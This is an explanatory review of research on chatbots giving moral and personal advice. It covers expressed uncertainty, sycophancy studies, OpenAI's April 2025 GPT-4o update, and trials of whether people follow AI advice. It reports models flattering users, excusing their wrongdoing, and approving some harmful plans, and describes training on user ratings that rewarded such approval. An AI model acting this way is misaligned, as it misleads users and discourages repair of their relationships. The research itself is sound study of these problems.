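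Sources can help with the facts in a dilemma. If ChatGPT tells the laptop seller that she could get $300 online, a link to recent sales lets her check. If similar laptops sell for $210, breaking her promise would gain her only $10, and she may see no reason to do it. But she can't learn from sales records whether a $100 gain would justify breaking it. A link to a philosopher's essay could give her a good argument or show that a respected person holds a view, but ChatGPT could probably find a real essay for the opposite view too. Since links can make an answer seem more credible even to people who don't open them, a citation could make one side of a moral disagreement look like an established fact.

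Contradictions within an answer carry over better to moral advice, because users can spot them without knowing the right answer. If ChatGPT says that a promise matters more than any sum of money and then recommends selling to the stranger for an extra $100, something is wrong with its argument. But many of the inconsistencies in chatbots' moral advice appear only when someone rewords the question or tells the story from another person's side. An interface could show the seller how ChatGPT answers her uncle's version of the story, but no one has tested whether she would then rely on it more sensibly.

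Stated uncertainty is the hardest to carry over because it can mean several things. "I'm not sure" may mean that ChatGPT lacks a fact, such as whether the uncle has turned down another laptop. It may also mean that the model's answer is unreliable, or that the considerations are closely balanced and thoughtful people disagree. The seller can call her uncle for a missing fact, or ask someone else if the answer is unreliable. If the considerations are balanced, the doubt may be the most accurate part of the advice, and she would be wrong to treat it as a sign of a bad adviser.

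The wording of a statement of uncertainty may affect what people think caused the uncertainty. In the medical experiment, Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system expressed uncertainty. About 21% of those who read first-person phrases blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who read impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (52% against 41%). "People disagree about this" might therefore describe a moral disagreement better than "I'm not sure", though it would mislead the seller if ChatGPT had actually misunderstood her story.

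Steyvers and colleagues matched the degree of doubt expressed to the model's accuracy, but researchers can't do this when there is no agreed right answer. They could instead match it to how many people would agree with the advice, though 90% confidence would then only be a prediction that 90% of people would agree.

However, users may know more that is relevant to their ethical decisions than to factual quizzes. Steyvers and colleagues' participants could make little use of a warning because few of them knew the answers. The seller knows her uncle, what she said to him and how much she needs the money. A warning that ChatGPT doesn't know these things could prompt her to consider them, so it might help her more than a similar warning helped people with a physics question.

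Chatbots may also express too little moral uncertainty. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how LLMs and people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. People often declined to choose when the considerations were closely balanced, but the models rarely did, even when they had the option. GPT-4o did often refuse or evade the trolley problem, but a refusal doesn't show users that the question is close.

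AI advice can also reduce users' own uncertainty. In the first two studies in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI suspended judgment 36% and 44% of the time, and the option of consulting an AI almost eliminated this. In a later study, AI advice nearly doubled people's confidence. On a factual question, replacing "I don't know" with an answer is an improvement if the advice is right. But someone deciding whether to leave her partner may have good reason to say she doesn't know yet, and may need another month to find out.

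## Chatbots that take the user's side

Advice can also go wrong through sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than is warranted. Suppose the laptop seller has already sold to the stranger and asks ChatGPT whether she treated her uncle badly. A sycophantic reply would be that she was sensible about money and that her uncle will understand. She would probably like to believe this, and she can't look up whether it is true.

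Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models approve of what users have done, and ran three experiments on how that approval affects people. They studied support for users' actions and self-image, which a chatbot can give even while disagreeing with what users say. For example, if a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, a chatbot can flatter her by disagreeing and telling her she did what was right for her.

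### How often models approve of users

The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers tested them between March and August 2025 on three sets of prompts. An earlier version with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives many of the figures for individual models, as does The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize and more likely to double down*.

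| Prompts | Human approval | Average model approval | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 87% | 77–94% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors readers had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% | 18–79% |
| 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions | Not measured | 47% | 22–71% |

For the requests for advice, nearly all the human answers were highly rated Reddit comments, and a few came from advice columnists. GPT-4o sorted human and model answers by whether they explicitly approved of the user's action, explicitly disapproved, or did neither. The approval rate is

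approval rate = approvals / (approvals + disapprovals)

so answers without an explicit stance do not count.

Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did, but the 49 is roughly the gap in percentage points. For the requests for advice, the models' approval rate was 87%, more than twice the human rate of 39% and 48 points above it. A literal 49% increase would have put the models' rate at about 58%. The gap for the Reddit posts was 51 points, and Stanford University (2026) describes the 49% figure as covering both sets.

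The counts in the earlier version also show what happens if the answers without an explicit stance stay in:

| Answers to requests for advice | Approve | Disapprove | No explicit stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Average of the 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% |

The models approved about twice as often as humans did, but differed from them more by hardly ever criticising anyone. Someone who asks a chatbot about her plans will usually get no explicit verdict, but any verdict she does get will nearly always be favourable.

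Users may not notice the approval. According to Stanford University, the models rarely told users they were "right" and tended to use neutral, academic language. One user had pretended to a girlfriend that they were unemployed for two years. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship apart from money.

The Reddit posts came from "Am I the Asshole?", the forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used. In one, the poster had searched everywhere in a park for a bin, found none, and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree branch. The top commenter explained that the park had no bins because visitors should take their rubbish home, and that bins can attract vermin. GPT-4o said it was unfortunate that the park had not provided bins, and called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

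The researchers' main figure, an average approval rate of 51%, comes from having the models give only a verdict on each Reddit post. The average rose to 56% when the models could answer freely. The human rate was 0% because of how the researchers chose the posts, so the comparison makes the models look worse than a fairer one would. A model that gave verdicts by coin toss would approve of half the posters without favouring anyone.

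Some of the approval could also come from the bias towards answering "no" that Cheung, Maier and Lieder found in several models, because "no" is also the flattering answer to "Am I in the wrong?" But neither explanation accounts for how much the models differed. Gemini cleared only 18% of the authors and Qwen cleared 79%, so LLMs do not have to approve this often.

The third set of statements included a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submit it. The average approval rate was 47%, but this again leaves out most of the answers because it counts only those that took an explicit stance. GPT-5 took one on 8% of the statements in this set, and approved of about 4% of all the statements in the set. The 4% figure may understate the problem, because a model can help someone carry out a bad plan without commenting on it, and the researchers could not reliably separate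 such help from neutral answers.

Companies have since replaced most of these models, and the 2025 rates do not describe the chatbots they released in late 2026. But newer models are not necessarily less approving. On requests for advice, GPT-5 approved 91% of the time when it took a stance, the same as GPT-4o.

### How approval changes people's view of a conflict

The researchers registered their plans for all three experiments in advance and recruited 2,405 people in the US. In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from Reddit. Readers had blamed the author of each post, but GPT-4o had not. In one dispute, a man tells his parents at a family Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant, although his brother's wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. His brother's wife finds out and cries for the rest of the day.

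Participants then read one of two replies. One said the man had been thoughtful and should not feel guilty, and the other said he had been inconsiderate and could have waited.

In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as one over not inviting a sibling to a party, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

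The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on scales from 1 to 7, when the reply or chatbot approved of them than when it disapproved. Willingness to repair combines three statements: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined disputes, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
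| Imagined disputes, with an AI or human label | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chats about real conflicts | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chats, perhaps because people knew more about their own conflicts and had already formed a view of them. Judging by the percentages, people who talked to the disapproving chatbot still rated themselves at about 4.2 for being in the right, slightly above the middle of the scale, while those who talked to the approving one rated themselves at about 5.2.

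Participants who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Their instructions were to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so they probably followed the reply's verdict more closely than they would in a real apology.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot and no group without advice, so, like the trolley experiment, they can't separate the effect of approval from that of disapproval. Cheng and colleagues say that participants often read supposedly neutral replies as approval. That is a reason to leave out a neutral chatbot, but a group that received no reply would have avoided this problem.

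The disapproving chatbot was also biased, because it treated every user as wrong even though the researchers had chosen conflicts in which a reasonable person could support either side. Some people with little to apologise for must have spent eight rounds defending themselves. The live experiment therefore compared a chatbot that always excused users with one that always blamed them, and people might respond differently to one that weighs each case.

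Still, the approving chatbot resembled the products people were using in 2025. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations without the hidden instructions, both approved of users about as often as it did. The approving chatbot encouraged people to consider the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages. How rarely it did this could explain why approval discourages apologies, but the researchers did not test this separately.

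### Trust in a chatbot that approves

People preferred the chatbot that took their side. In the live chats, its users rated the quality of the answers 0.46 points higher out of 7 than the disapproving chatbot's users did, and their likelihood of using the chatbot again 0.61 points higher. They also trusted its competence 0.43 points more and its morals 0.45 points more, on a scale from 0 to 7.

These differences of 8% to 13% are modest. The disapproving chatbot still scored at least 5 for both kinds of trust, even though it had told people that their behaviour was unacceptable. Unsurprisingly, people prefer approval to blanket condemnation, but the result does not show that they would prefer it to fair criticism. Park and colleagues' participants often chose an adviser that supposedly opposed their decision, although many of them may have agreed with the adviser.

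The experiment with labels suggests that greater trust does not explain why the approving replies influenced people. Everyone read replies written by an AI, but half the participants believed that another person had written theirs. The AI label lowered moral trust by 1.09 points, trust in competence by 0.56 and the rated quality of the reply by 0.64. It also made people less likely to want to return. But it did not significantly change how much the replies affected people's sense of being in the right or their willingness to repair the relationship.

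This matches the experiments in which ChatGPT influenced people about as much as advisers they trusted more. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports a similar result for explicit warnings.

Approval had more influence on people who considered the adviser more objective. After an approving reply, they felt more in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship. This is only a correlation, and people may call a reply objective because they agree with it. Approval did not make the chatbot seem biased, however. In the live chats, 7% of people with the approving chatbot described it as objective or unbiased without being asked, as did 8% of people with the disapproving one.

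Tone mattered less than the label. In the first experiment, some replies sounded like a close friend ("Hey there") and others were neutral and machine-like. The tone had no significant effect on how people judged the dispute or whether they wanted to repair the relationship.

Tone did affect moral trust. When the tone was neutral, people gave the approving reply 0.61 points more moral trust than the disapproving one. When the tone was warm, the gap fell to 0.04 points (0.61 − 0.57). A chatbot may be able to criticise someone kindly without seeming less moral than one that flatters them, though the 0.57-point drop only just reached statistical significance.

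### Warm answers and fact-checking

A chatbot can also be friendly without taking anyone's side. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, May 2026) tested whether a friendly manner makes people less careful with facts. In the study, 199 people answered six difficult questions, such as when a country first recognised internet access as a human right. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. It was neutral with some participants, while with others it opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Everyone could check the answers online, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

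When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 1.1 to 3.9). Warmth did not significantly reduce people's accuracy on those questions or change whether they checked the answers. Checking depended much more on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one page outside AI tools for every question, and 63 never opened one.

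People who trusted chatbots more as a source of information were less likely to check other sources and more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. Trust and reliance went together here, unlike in the experiment with labels. But Yazan and colleagues compared people who generally trust chatbots with people who don't, whereas Cheng and colleagues changed how much people trusted one reply. General trust in chatbots could predict who checks answers even if lowering trust in a single reply does little to reduce that reply's influence.

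Yazan and colleagues describe this trust as an attitude that people brought to the task, but they measured it afterwards. Someone who had just accepted six answers without checking them may have reported more trust to justify having done so.

It is unclear why warmth affected agreement in this study but not people's judgments in the disputes Cheng and colleagues studied. Perhaps warmth matters more when people have no opinion of their own, as with the history of internet rights, whereas most people have some idea of who was to blame for a ruined Christmas. Asking her uncle would be the closest the seller could come to checking ChatGPT's reassurance.

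### Training on users' approval

If people rate approving answers more highly, a company that trains or selects models by user ratings may unintentionally make those models sycophantic. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets a reward score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Companies combine several signals into the score, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

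The weight given to each signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80% of the total and popularity for 20%, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If the two count equally, the flattering answer does, 0.75 to 0.65.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT more sycophantic, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this explanation an early assessment and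 did not publish figures showing how much each change contributed.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release checks did not test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI followed the users' response and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

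OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later said that one of its biggest lessons was recognising how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

Companies other than OpenAI may also have followed users' preferences in this way. According to The Decoder, former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin said that developers deliberately trained a model to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

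Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem, because the behaviour that does harm also brings users back. The April update only partly supports this, since OpenAI withdrew it within days, after a public backlash. The commentary *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* may reconcile these facts by arguing that choosing models by thumbs ratings and user trials favours sycophancy until it becomes absurd. If so, complaints may stop a chatbot from praising everything users do, but not from gently telling them that they were not to blame for an argument. Cheng and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the update, already gave users this kind of reassurance.

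Users also protested in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many said they missed GPT-4o's warmth or felt attached to it, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. These protests are weak evidence that people want sycophancy, because the version they wanted back was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and people can miss a familiar manner without wanting flattery. They do show that a company may face a backlash if it changes a personality its users like.

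### When a chatbot should take the user's side

Researchers need a standard for how much approval is right before they can call a model's approval excessive. Meng's *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (*Science*, July 2026), a comment on the study, questions the human answers that Cheng and colleagues used as their standard. Meng doubts that highly rated online comments and expert responses reflect how people treat each other in everyday life, where they also flatter each other. If the seller asked a close friend instead of Reddit, the friend might well say she had done nothing wrong.

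In their published reply, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single standard is ideal, because users treat a chatbot as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant. They chose strangers with no stake in the dispute as their standard because many people expect a chatbot to be neutral. The judgments of paid online workers gave similar results. They say it is still unclear whether friends would differ from the models more or less than strangers do.

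This is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but it doesn't make Reddit's verdicts correct. Reddit's readers hear only one side, and the researchers took the verdict from the top comment. In one of the four disputes in the experiments, a rich parent bought a cousin's 14-year-old daughter the same designer purse and expensive jewellery as their own daughter. The girl's mother was furious because she could not match the gift. Reddit blamed the parent, but many thoughtful people would call the gift generous, or at worst tactless. A model that disagrees with Reddit here is not necessarily flattering the user.

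Meng also warns that making chatbots less sycophantic could make them seem less empathetic and harder to use. Cheng and colleagues reply that they tested warmth separately from approval, and that warmth did not account for the effects (both quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Their results suggest that a company could keep a chatbot's friendly tone while making it criticise users more, but users would probably still rate it lower and be less inclined to use it again.

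Another limitation is that the researchers measured intentions rather than behaviour. Nobody sent the messages from the imagined disputes, and the researchers did not follow up the people in the live chats to see whether they apologised. Half a point less willingness to repair a relationship might mean that many people never make an apology they owed, or it might disappear by the next morning. More apologies would not always be better either, since some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

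Sometimes people need to hear that they are right. A woman who blames herself whenever her partner loses his temper could be worse off with a chatbot that looks for fault on both sides. The test with Reddit posts can't detect this mistake, because a model that blamed every author would get a perfect score. A better test would include posts whose authors were judged not at fault by readers, and count how often a model wrongly blames them. The earlier version of the paper lists a balanced set of 4,000 posts that would allow this comparison, but the published approval rates cover only the 2,000 whose authors Reddit users had blamed.

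## Whether people act on personal advice and benefit from it

Most experiments on chatbots' advice end minutes after people read it, so they measure judgments and intentions, such as whether someone plans to apologise. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked participants two to three weeks later what they had done. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

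### A trial of advice from GPT-4o

The trial included 2,302 people, broadly representative of UK adults. In July 2025, each chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often felt lonely or had hurt others in ways they might regret. The researchers then randomly assigned about 2,050 people to discuss a personal problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The other 250 or so, the comparison group, discussed a hobby or interest with it for the same time.

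For the conversations about problems, the researchers also randomly varied GPT-4o's hidden instructions in three ways:

- The safety instructions were either brief or detailed. The detailed ones told it to give only evidence-based advice and to refer people to an expert when necessary.
- The instructions asked either for any advice that might help or for specific steps the person could take.
- The instructions either included personal information, such as the person's age and questionnaire answers, or left it out.

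At the follow-up, 75.6% of people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 to 22 percentage points. Personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, an effect only just distinguishable from zero. The other two instructions made no detectable difference.

People followed advice about health (73.0%) more often than advice about relationships (70.5%) or careers (64.8%). All three figures are below the overall 75.6%, so the researchers must have calculated them differently, and the figures are useful only for comparing topics. Religious people, younger people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to say they had followed the advice. The result for religion fits the finding by Zheng and colleagues that Americans who are more religious ask chatbots for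 moral advice more often.

### Serious problems and high stakes

People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and more than 60% of the time even when the stakes were highest. The researchers had expected that people might follow advice mainly when little depended on it. They had GPT-4o rate the most important advice in each conversation on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. People were most likely to follow advice about moderately serious problems, but 62% of those who called their problem very severe still followed the advice.

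Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people do not rely on a chatbot less when more is at stake, and that developers should therefore build in safeguards instead of counting on users' discretion. The evidence for this is limited. People followed advice slightly less at higher stakes in the study's estimate, and the interval only just included zero, so they may have been a little more cautious. Participants also mostly raised fairly low-stakes problems, so the result may not hold for a decision like ending a marriage.

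### What "followed the advice" means

Nobody observed participants following advice. Some may have misremembered what they did, or said yes because they thought the researchers hoped for it.

A single yes also covers a whole conversation, in which GPT-4o may have made a dozen suggestions. If a person acts on each suggestion with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of acting on at least one of n suggestions is

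chance = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

GPT-4o gave advice much more often when people discussed a personal problem than when they discussed a hobby, so the 16-point gap could partly reflect the number of suggestions rather than how persuasive each one was. For example, someone who acts on one suggestion in ten has a 61% chance of following at least one of nine suggestions and a 77% chance of following at least one of 14, which is close to the trial's figures for hobbies and personal problems respectively. Within the conversations about problems, people who followed the advice had also received slightly more of it.

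Dropout is a smaller concern because about 95% of participants completed the follow-up, and the completion rate did not differ detectably between groups. Even if none of the dropouts had followed the advice, the share who followed it on personal problems would fall only to about 72%.

Some people would have taken the same action without any advice. A man who asks how to get fit may already have decided to start running. The researchers can't use the hobby group to tell how common this is, because it received different advice about different things. They would have needed a group with the same problems and no advice, whom they could later ask whether they had started running, called their sister or applied for a new job.

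*Bloom*, a study of an exercise app, shows how much difference such a group can make. *Bloom* (2025) compared a version with an LLM to one without. Weekly activity rose by 334 units among people who had the LLM, which would look impressive on its own, but it rose by 346 among those who did not. (The unit, the MET-minute, combines the length and intensity of exercise.)

In the UK trial, people were more likely to follow GPT-4o's advice if it had surprised them, even after the researchers controlled for how strongly they intended to follow it. This suggests that GPT-4o did more than repeat people's existing plans. However, the finding is a correlation, and surprising advice may also be easier to remember three weeks later.

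Regular records would be better evidence than one question at the end of a study because people have less to remember, though they can still leave things out. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, participants logged their meals every day, and the researchers compared the first week with the last.

### Effects on well-being

Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being before the conversation, immediately after it and at the follow-up. Their well-being score combines answers to ten questionnaires on subjects including mood, sleep, work and social life. The table shows differences in how much this score changed from before the conversation, with 95% intervals in brackets. One unit is roughly one standard deviation, so all the differences are small.

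| Comparison | Immediately afterwards | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed a problem, compared with a hobby | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Discussed a problem with a personalised chatbot, compared with a hobby | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Followed advice about a problem, compared with not following it | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
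| Followed advice about a hobby, compared with not following it | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

According to the researchers' discussion, both kinds of conversation temporarily improved well-being, but people who spent 20 minutes discussing a problem improved less than the hobby group. By the follow-up, both groups had roughly returned to their starting levels. The abstract's statement that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being" refers only to the difference between the two groups.

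People who followed the advice improved more than those who did not. This doesn't necessarily mean the advice worked, because the difference was at least as large for advice about hobbies. Perhaps doing almost anything new is good for people. People who were already motivated to change their lives may also have both followed the advice and felt better, or people who like to give encouraging answers may have said that they did both.

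Both groups had the same amount of GPT-4o's friendly attention, so the comparison isolates the effect of discussing a problem and getting advice on it. After a few weeks, any average benefit over a chat about a hobby was very small. The comparison can't show whether either conversation was better than none, because no group went without one, and it doesn't show how GPT-4o compares with a friend or a counsellor.

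The trial also found no sign that personal advice harmed people's mental health more than talking about hobbies did. On short questionnaires for depression and anxiety, about 6–8% of people in each group got noticeably worse or crossed the threshold for a possible disorder. The trial could still have missed a serious but rare harm, particularly since it tested one supervised conversation and did not recruit people in crisis.

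A broad well-being score may also not reflect the benefits of good advice. Someone who settles an argument with her sister may see little change in a score that includes her sleep and her job. When the advice is about a moral problem, the user's well-being may be the wrong measure, because the benefit can go mostly to someone else.

Repeated use of a chatbot designed for well-being might do more good than a single conversation. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app for students, that found small improvements in positive mood, loneliness and belonging. The standardised effects were about 0.03 for loneliness and 0.04 for belonging.

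### Five days with a personalised chatbot

Personal information brought a small benefit in the UK trial. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined what happens when a chatbot knows its users better and talks to them repeatedly. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Topics included setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation, for instance about a broken promise.

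The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots. One had no information about them. The second had a summary of their conversations from previous days. The third had a profile based on a survey they had completed beforehand, which took about 26 minutes and covered their personality, values, hobbies and recent life events. Participants rated the two personalised chatbots 0.8 to 0.9 points higher on a 7-point scale for seeming to know them.

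The table shows how far the results for each personalised chatbot differed from those for the one without personal information.

| Outcome | With memory | With survey profile |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's competence, first day (11-point scale) | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice (1–7) | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Willingness to act on the day's advice, first day (1–7) | −0.34 | −0.39 |
| "Impossible" suggestions accepted (0–10) | +0.12 | +0.17 |
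| Confidence in solving one's own problems (1–5) | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Regret about sharing information (1–7) | +0.08 | +0.14 |

Only the differences in willingness to act were statistically significant. Akbulut and colleagues did not ask about trust directly, but they measured competence and comfort, which are closely related to it, and personalisation had no significant effect on either. Over the five days, all three groups came to see their chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. Repeated use seems to affect these impressions more than personalisation does, but about 10% of participants dropped out, and the results exclude anyone who quit because they disliked the chatbot.

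People were less willing to act on the personalised chatbots' advice at first, which seems to conflict with the UK result. The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot appears to know them too soon. That can't fully explain the result for the chatbot with memory, which had no previous conversations to draw on during the first day. The researchers acknowledge that the cause may be its instructions, which differed from the non-personalised chatbot's. The gap for the chatbot with the survey profile narrowed to between 0.1 and 0.2 points by the last day, judging by the researchers' estimates. The two studies also measured different things, since this one asked about intentions the same day and the UK study asked about actions weeks later.

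To measure over-reliance, the researchers asked participants at the end to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip and paid them a small amount for each use that was physically possible. An AI assistant offered everyone the same 20 suggestions, half of them supposedly impossible. Personalisation did not significantly change how many of the supposedly impossible suggestions participants accepted. However, some of these uses look possible. For example, a magnetised paperclip can replace a compass needle, and a paperclip can weigh down paper if there isn't much wind. Even with a better list, copying an idea about paperclips is very different from letting a chatbot decide how to treat a partner.

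The study had no general measure of well-being. The closest measures were people's confidence in handling problems and their regret about what they had shared, and personalisation affected neither. The researchers also cite a 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues in which a chatbot with access to past conversations did no more for people's social and emotional health than one without that access, but seemed more like a friend.

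After five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Those who used the non-personalised chatbot or the one with memory also became less comfortable asking humans, but those whose chatbot had the survey profile did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. If chatbots make people reluctant to consult friends, the harm could outweigh any benefit from the advice. But every participant used a chatbot, so the decline might have come from spending that time thinking about difficult relationships.

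### Whether the advice was good

High uptake is less worrying if the advice is sound. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 with Reddit users who answer requests for help with self-discipline. For each of 50 posts, they collected four replies: the comment with the most votes, another highly rated comment, and one reply from each model. The judges were 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, personal trainers, counsellors and human resources staff. They did not know who or what had written each reply.

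The judges ranked both models above both human comments overall and rated them higher on all six qualities, including likely effectiveness, respect and how well the reply suited the person. The models' lead grew when the judges imagined the person following the advice for several months. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on everything except avoiding flattery, but the judges did not clearly rank one above the other.

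Length may explain part of the models' lead. For the 25 posts with reported word counts, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top comments averaged 113. In a second experiment, an LLM's revisions brought the human comments close to GPT-4o's level but also made them nearly three times as long. The judges could therefore have been rewarding thoroughness, which makes advice better, or just the appearance of it.

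Kumar and colleagues excluded distressing posts, did not test whether the advice was safe, and measured only how good it seemed. The judges expected GPT-4o's advice to bring more lasting benefit than Reddit's, but in the UK trial its personal advice improved well-being no more than a chat about hobbies did. Both results can be true, because advice can be better than a Reddit comment and still make very little difference.

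Advice that seems good in tests can also fail in conversation. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a study led by Andrew Bean in which models that did well on standard tests did much worse with real users. People often didn't know what information to give, and they struggled to tell good information from bad in the models' replies. Testing advice on Reddit posts doesn't reveal the first problem, because a post already includes the details the poster thought important.

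### Why high uptake is not over-reliance

The share of people who follow advice isn't enough to establish over-reliance, because it doesn't show how good the advice was. Suppose that in each of two towns, a chatbot gives suitable advice to 90 people and unsuitable advice to 10. In the first town, 75 people follow the suitable advice and one follows the unsuitable advice. In the second, 66 follow the suitable advice and all 10 follow the unsuitable advice. Uptake is 76% in both towns, but only the second has an obvious problem with over-reliance. The first might have some under-reliance, since 15 people didn't follow advice that suited them.

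The UK trial hardly tested whether people reject bad advice, because GPT-4o apparently gave little of it and the researchers removed most of what it gave. A second model checked every reply and replaced any that it judged harmful. When the researchers later reviewed the flagged replies, they found that only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages had been potentially harmful. Without the check, 22 participants would have seen at least one. This is reassuring about GPT-4o, although the experts whose ratings trained the checking model often disagreed about what was harmful.

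The finding about stakes is ambiguous for the same reason. If high-stakes advice is as good as low-stakes advice, following both equally often may be sensible. For example, few people would be wrong to follow the advice "Speak to a lawyer before you resign", even though it concerns a serious matter. People should check advice more carefully when the stakes are higher, but the researchers did not report whether participants had asked a doctor, a colleague or their partner before acting.

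Researchers could get better evidence by first having independent experts rate how well each piece of advice suits the person, with access to facts the person had not told the chatbot. They could then compare how often people followed good and poor advice. Giving people harmful advice to see who takes it would be unethical, but researchers could randomly leave out a useful consideration, such as how the other person in a dispute might see it, and check whether anyone notices. They would also need the missing comparison group of people with the same problems who get no advice, and some record of what people did, such as a message sent or an appointment kept.

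The people affected by the advice could also provide evidence. If a woman follows a chatbot's advice about a quarrel with her brother, he can say whether she apologised and whether it helped. Researchers could check her account against his, though his would not settle who was right in the quarrel.

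## How often people ask chatbots to judge or decide for them

Researchers in the UK trial asked people to discuss their problems with GPT-4o, but many people also do this unprompted. In October 2026, the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, published a poll of 2,000 British adults. According to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, 21% of them said they use AI chatbots for personal guidance, including 42% of those in Generation Z.

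It is hard to tell whether this is becoming more common. Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice* reports that 18% of Britons had used AI for advice on a personal problem as of July 2025, but that includes people who tried it only once. More people may trust chatbots with such questions than ask them. In a UK survey by the Oxford Internet Institute, 38% said they trust LLMs for advice on personal relationships.

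In the October 2026 poll, 54% of people who use AI for personal advice found it more helpful than friends and family, and 30% found the two equally helpful. Those who found it more helpful make up only about 11% of all adults surveyed, and the group of users probably leaves out people who stopped asking a chatbot because they found it unhelpful.

The published figures on using AI for personal guidance do not show how often people ask for help thinking through a decision and how often they ask the chatbot to make it. A woman thinking of leaving her husband, for example, may ask for a list of things to consider or may ask whether she should leave him. Researchers can use chat records to tell these requests apart.

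### Verdicts and considerations

In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), Cheng, Lam and colleagues sorted people's messages to chatbots by whether the sender was asking for a verdict or for help reaching one. They call requests for a verdict "oracle" use, after the oracle that ancient Greeks consulted at Delphi. If the laptop seller asks "Was I unfair to my uncle?", she wants a verdict, whereas "How might other people see this?" is a request for considerations she can use to reach her own.

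They defined eight roles that a user can give a chatbot, two for each of four tasks. The examples here are adapted to the laptop sale.

| Task | Role when the user wants a verdict | Role when the user wants help |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Is my uncle angry with me?" | Contextualizer: "What might his short reply mean?" |
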